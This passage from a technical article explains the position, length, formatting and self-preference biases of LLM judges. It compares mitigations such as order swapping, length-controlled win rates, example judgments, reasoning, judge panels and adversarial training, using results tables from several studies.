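The program can then average the two results, giving X half a point if each response won once. Or it can use the rule from Zheng and colleagues, which counts a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders and otherwise records a tie. If a tie is worth half a point, the two rules differ only when the judge picks a response in one order and calls a tie in the other. If it picked X, for example, X gets 0.75 points under averaging and 0.5 under the tie rule.

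The logistic model of position bias shows what averaging cancels. If $d$ is how much better the judge finds X, $b$ is how much it favours the first slot, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, X's average chance of winning is

$$\bar{P} = \frac{\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)}{2}$$

| Quality gap $d$ | Position bias $b$ | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
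| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 73.1% |

When two responses are equally good, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders cancels the position bias exactly. When one response is better, its average is still too low, and the stronger the bias, the larger the error. Averaging stops position from favouring either response, but a judge that chooses mostly by position still provides little information about quality.

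Zheng and colleagues also describe an option that takes less compute: judging each pair once, in a random order. Over thousands of pairs, each model appears in each position about equally often, so position bias averages out in its win rate, though individual verdicts are as biased as before.

In the last row of the table, the judge is more likely to pick X in one order and Y in the other, so the tie rule would usually record a tie. But the average of the judge's probabilities across the two orders still favours X, and in this model it always favours the better response, however strong the bias. A team that can see the probabilities can therefore average them before picking a winner.

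*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared two ways of combining judgments from both presentation orders on RewardBench, giving ties half credit. Combining one verdict from each order gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. GPT-4o gained at most one point from averaging first. The drawback is that averaging first produces a winner even on pairs where the two orders disagree. Llama's mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265.

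### When a conflict becomes a tie

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, and one response in each pair is clearly better. The judge is right in both orders on 76 pairs, wrong in both on 4, and gives conflicting verdicts on 20. With one randomly chosen order per pair, it would be right on about 86, because it would get about half of the 20 conflicting pairs right. With the tie rule, it would be right on only 76, because the rule would turn those ten or so correct verdicts into ties, along with about ten wrong ones.

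The judge still scores 86% if ties get half credit, but if only exact matches count, its score falls by half the conflict rate.

Human raters also call ties, so the tie rule can raise agreement with them. If they call a tie on a share $t$ of the conflicting pairs, the tie rule matches them on that share, while a single verdict matches them on a share $(1-t)/2$. The tie rule therefore gives higher agreement when $t$ is more than one third.

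### Nine strategies on five judges

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested nine strategies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, 200 LLMBar pairs and 375 pairs built to isolate particular biases. The main results cover five of the strategies: a minimal prompt as the baseline, swapping with the tie rule, a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of the last three. None is an impartiality instruction, so the experiment does not directly compare these methods with telling a judge to be fair.

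The table shows how often each judge matched the human or benchmark verdict, in per cent.

| Judge | MT-Bench: minimal | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: minimal | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
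| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. Both gains remain significant after correction for the experiment's 20 comparisons, but Llama's 4.5-point gain does not. Flash reached the highest agreement of all and cost about a tenth of a cent per evaluation, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude. The rubric alone changed agreement by no more than about two points.

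Swapping alone slightly raised every judge's agreement on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. The LLMBar losses were 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama, and smaller for the other two. (The paper's text mentions losses of up to 13 points, but its own table does not support that figure.)

The tie rule can explain both results. Human raters called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while every judge except Claude did so on only 3% or 4% with the minimal prompt, so extra ties on close pairs could improve agreement. On LLMBar, one response is always better and Soumik counts only exact matches, so every tie is an error. The rule would produce GPT-4o's loss there if about 22% of its verdicts conflicted, which is close to the 21% of MT-Bench pairs it called ties after swapping. Soumik advises against swapping on adversarial pairs like LLMBar's, but that advice applies only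 to swapping with the tie rule and this scoring.

Claude's gain on MT-Bench had a different source. With the minimal prompt, it judged 98 pairs to be ties, close to the human raters' 97. But it had the lowest agreement of the five judges, so many of those ties must have been on the wrong pairs. The combination cut its ties to 50.

But better agreement did not mean less bias. The next table gives signed scores on the controlled pairs. A positive score means the judge preferred the formatted or longer response. Each formatting pair presents the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. In each length pair, a model had expanded one response without adding facts.

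| Judge | Formatting, minimal prompt | Length, minimal prompt | Length, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 |

On pairs of identical responses, position bias was at most 0.04.

The combined method moved four of the five judges towards the longer response. With only 50 length pairs, each change is uncertain, but reasoning alone moved the same four judges in the same direction. Step-by-step reasoning may identify more strengths in a longer response, and the rubric's criteria for completeness and depth of reasoning could add to this effect.

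Reasoning reduced the preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. With the combined method, the figures were 0.74 and 0.73. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude always chose the formatted version for maths but had no preference in creative writing.

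Soumik recommends converting all responses to the same format before judging, but did not test this. Like hiding the assistants' names, the conversion would remove a possible source of bias, but it would also remove formatting that helps the reader.

### Adjusting win rates for length

Swapping does nothing about length, which AlpacaEval handles after the judge has finished. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on a model and a fixed baseline model:

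$$\log\frac{P(\text{model wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = \theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall difference between the model and the baseline. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function limits the influence of extreme length differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

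The researchers then set the length term to zero, calculate the model's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results. This estimates what the win rate would be if the two models wrote responses of equal length. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 and the other terms are zero. When the model's response is one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers it 65% of the time, and the adjustment lowers this to 50%.

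The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game. When the researchers asked a GPT-4 model for concise or verbose answers, its raw win rate ranged from about 23% to 64%, but its adjusted win rate ranged only from about 42% to 52%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The main objection is that the regression does not identify why longer responses win. If they win because they include a useful step, $\phi$ captures that too, and setting the term to zero removes a real difference in quality. This probably happened in Hu and colleagues' test, where a length adjustment favoured concise answers that people disliked. The method also corrects only aggregate results, so a developer who trains a model on the judge's individual verdicts would still be rewarding length.

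### Showing the judge examples

Example judgments had a large effect on position bias in a 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues added three examples to their prompt, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. They also tried a shorter prompt that left out the instruction about position and the request for an explanation. They tested both changes on the same 80 pairs of similar answers, so the effects can be compared. The slot gap is the share of pairs on which the judge favoured the first slot minus the share on which it favoured the second.

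| Judge | Measure | Shortened prompt | Default prompt | Default with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Consistency | 22.5% | 23.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude-v1 | Slot gap | +72.5 | +75.0 | +10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Consistency | 38.8% | 46.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Slot gap | +53.7 | +48.8 | −12.5 |
| GPT-4 | Consistency | 62.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 | Slot gap | +32.5 | +25.0 | −2.5 |

Even if the instruction caused the entire difference in results between the first two prompts, it made Claude-v1 consistent on only one more question, GPT-3.5 on six more and GPT-4 on two more. The examples made them consistent on 32, 7 and 10 more questions, respectively.

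The examples also made GPT-3.5 switch from favouring the first slot to favouring the second. They did not make GPT-4 agree with people more often, and the longer prompts quadrupled the cost, so the researchers left the examples out of their main experiments. Worked examples were also the most effective prompt change in Xu and colleagues' later tests.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested small Qwen 3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). Turning reasoning on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency in a swap test from 83.4% to 91.3%, and its score on pairs where a model had padded the worse response from 73.9% to 83.5%.

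The gain in consistency was 20 points on the coding and maths pairs in RewardBench, 4 to 7 points on the safety pairs and the harder chat pairs, and zero on the ordinary chat pairs, where the judge was already consistent 95% of the time. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when it lets the judge work out which answer is right.

Reasoning also used computation more efficiently than example judgments did. It raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation, while seven example judgments raised it by 4.5 points for about eight times the computation. The exception was safety, where a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning.

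*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found almost the opposite for position bias. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B for a brief explanation before the verdict, and measured how much the judge's probability of preferring a response changed when they swapped the order of the responses. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average change was about 0.09 both with and without the explanation. But the average squared change, which gives large changes more weight, was 0.083 with the explanation and 0.037 without it.

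With an explanation, the average movement in GPT-4o's verdicts was nearly equal to the average squared movement. Since no movement can exceed 1, almost every movement must have been close to 0 or 1, so the verdict flipped completely on about 8% of the pairs and barely moved on the rest. Without an explanation, the total movement was the same, but more of it came from small shifts. The researchers think writing out one line of argument commits a judge to a verdict. If the order influences how the argument starts, the explanation turns a slight preference into a firm verdict.

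These results are less contradictory than they look, because Jayarao and colleagues used models trained to reason at length, while the other experiment asked ordinary models for a short explanation. The experiments also measured different things, and small shifts in probability matter only if they change the verdict. When the models chose between two responses and the researchers averaged their probabilities, the explanations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%.

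Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that training a model to reason reduces position bias in particular. When the better response was moved from the first slot to the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which the researchers class as reasoning models, lost 8% to 10% of their correct verdicts. Kimi K2, which is not classed as one, lost 25%. Averaged over all twelve biases in the benchmark, however, Kimi K2 lost about as many correct verdicts as o4-mini.

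### Panels of judges

Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise, but it also exaggerates any small preference for one slot.

A panel of different models helps only if their biases differ. The four judges that Awuni and colleagues tested tended to choose the response shown first, so their combined vote would still favour that response if they saw each pair in only one order. Such a panel would also need to judge each pair in both orders.

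Swapping the order of the responses also doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own model family, because that preference applies whichever position the response is in. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support the same responses received from a judge of the same family and from the other three judges. Averaged over both orders, the judge from the same family gave 6.7 percentage points more support. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama.

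Comparing how one judge treats different families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi seemed not to favour its own at all, mostly because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse.

A difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten that the researchers examined, which were typically about one point. A panel with one judge from each family offsets much of the judges' preference for their own family, because in a comparison between Gemma and Yi, each response has one judge inclined to favour it. But a response from a family with no judge on the panel doesn't get this advantage. Changing which families the judges came from changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

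### Training judges against bias

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples designed to mislead them. They started with ordinary pairs in which one response was better. For biases such as tone and length, GPT-4o then wrote additional responses that contained errors but had the misleading feature, such as a very confident tone. They discarded examples in which GPT-4o no longer considered the original response better. They trained the judge first on a small set of reasoning examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

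They also ran the same training without the misleading examples, which shows how much those examples contributed. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Correct verdicts lost to bias | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Without misleading examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| With misleading examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

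The misleading examples cut the share of lost verdicts by about half. They also lowered the score on JudgeBench by 3.7 points and on three other general benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Adding more of them did not reduce bias further and mostly lowered the general scores.

The judge trained on misleading examples may have overcorrected, because it was more accurate on the misleading pairs than on the original ones. For biases such as tone and formatting, only the worse response has the biasing feature, both in training and in the test. The judge may therefore have learned to vote against confident or well-formatted answers instead of ignoring tone and formatting. The test also covers the same types of bias as the training, so it does not show whether the judge would resist a new type.

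Training a judge does not by itself make it less biased. Three older specially trained judges, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, lost 32% to 42% of their correct verdicts in the same benchmark, compared with 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What each method costs and misses

| Method | Extra cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Twice the calls | Length, formatting and family preferences |
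| Random order | None | Position bias in individual verdicts |
| Length-controlled win rate | Almost none | Length bias in individual verdicts, and all other biases |
| Example judgments | About 4 times the cost with three examples | Possibly a bias towards the other slot |
| Reasoning | About 1.8 times the computation for Qwen 3 4B | Most of the preference for formatting, and often length bias |
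| Panel of models | One or more calls per judge | Biases that the judges share |
| Special training | Training data, computing power and access to the model's weights | Biases missing from the training data |

Combining these methods multiplies the computation. Three judges that each reason about every pair in both orders would use roughly eleven times the computation of one direct verdict, if reasoning increases each judge's computation as much as it did Qwen's. Having each judge then criticise its own verdict would at least double the number of calls.

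The best choice depends on how the team uses the verdicts. For a leaderboard built on thousands of comparisons, random order and a length adjustment can be enough, because only the totals matter. In training, the model learns from every verdict, so judging each pair in both orders is worth the extra computation.
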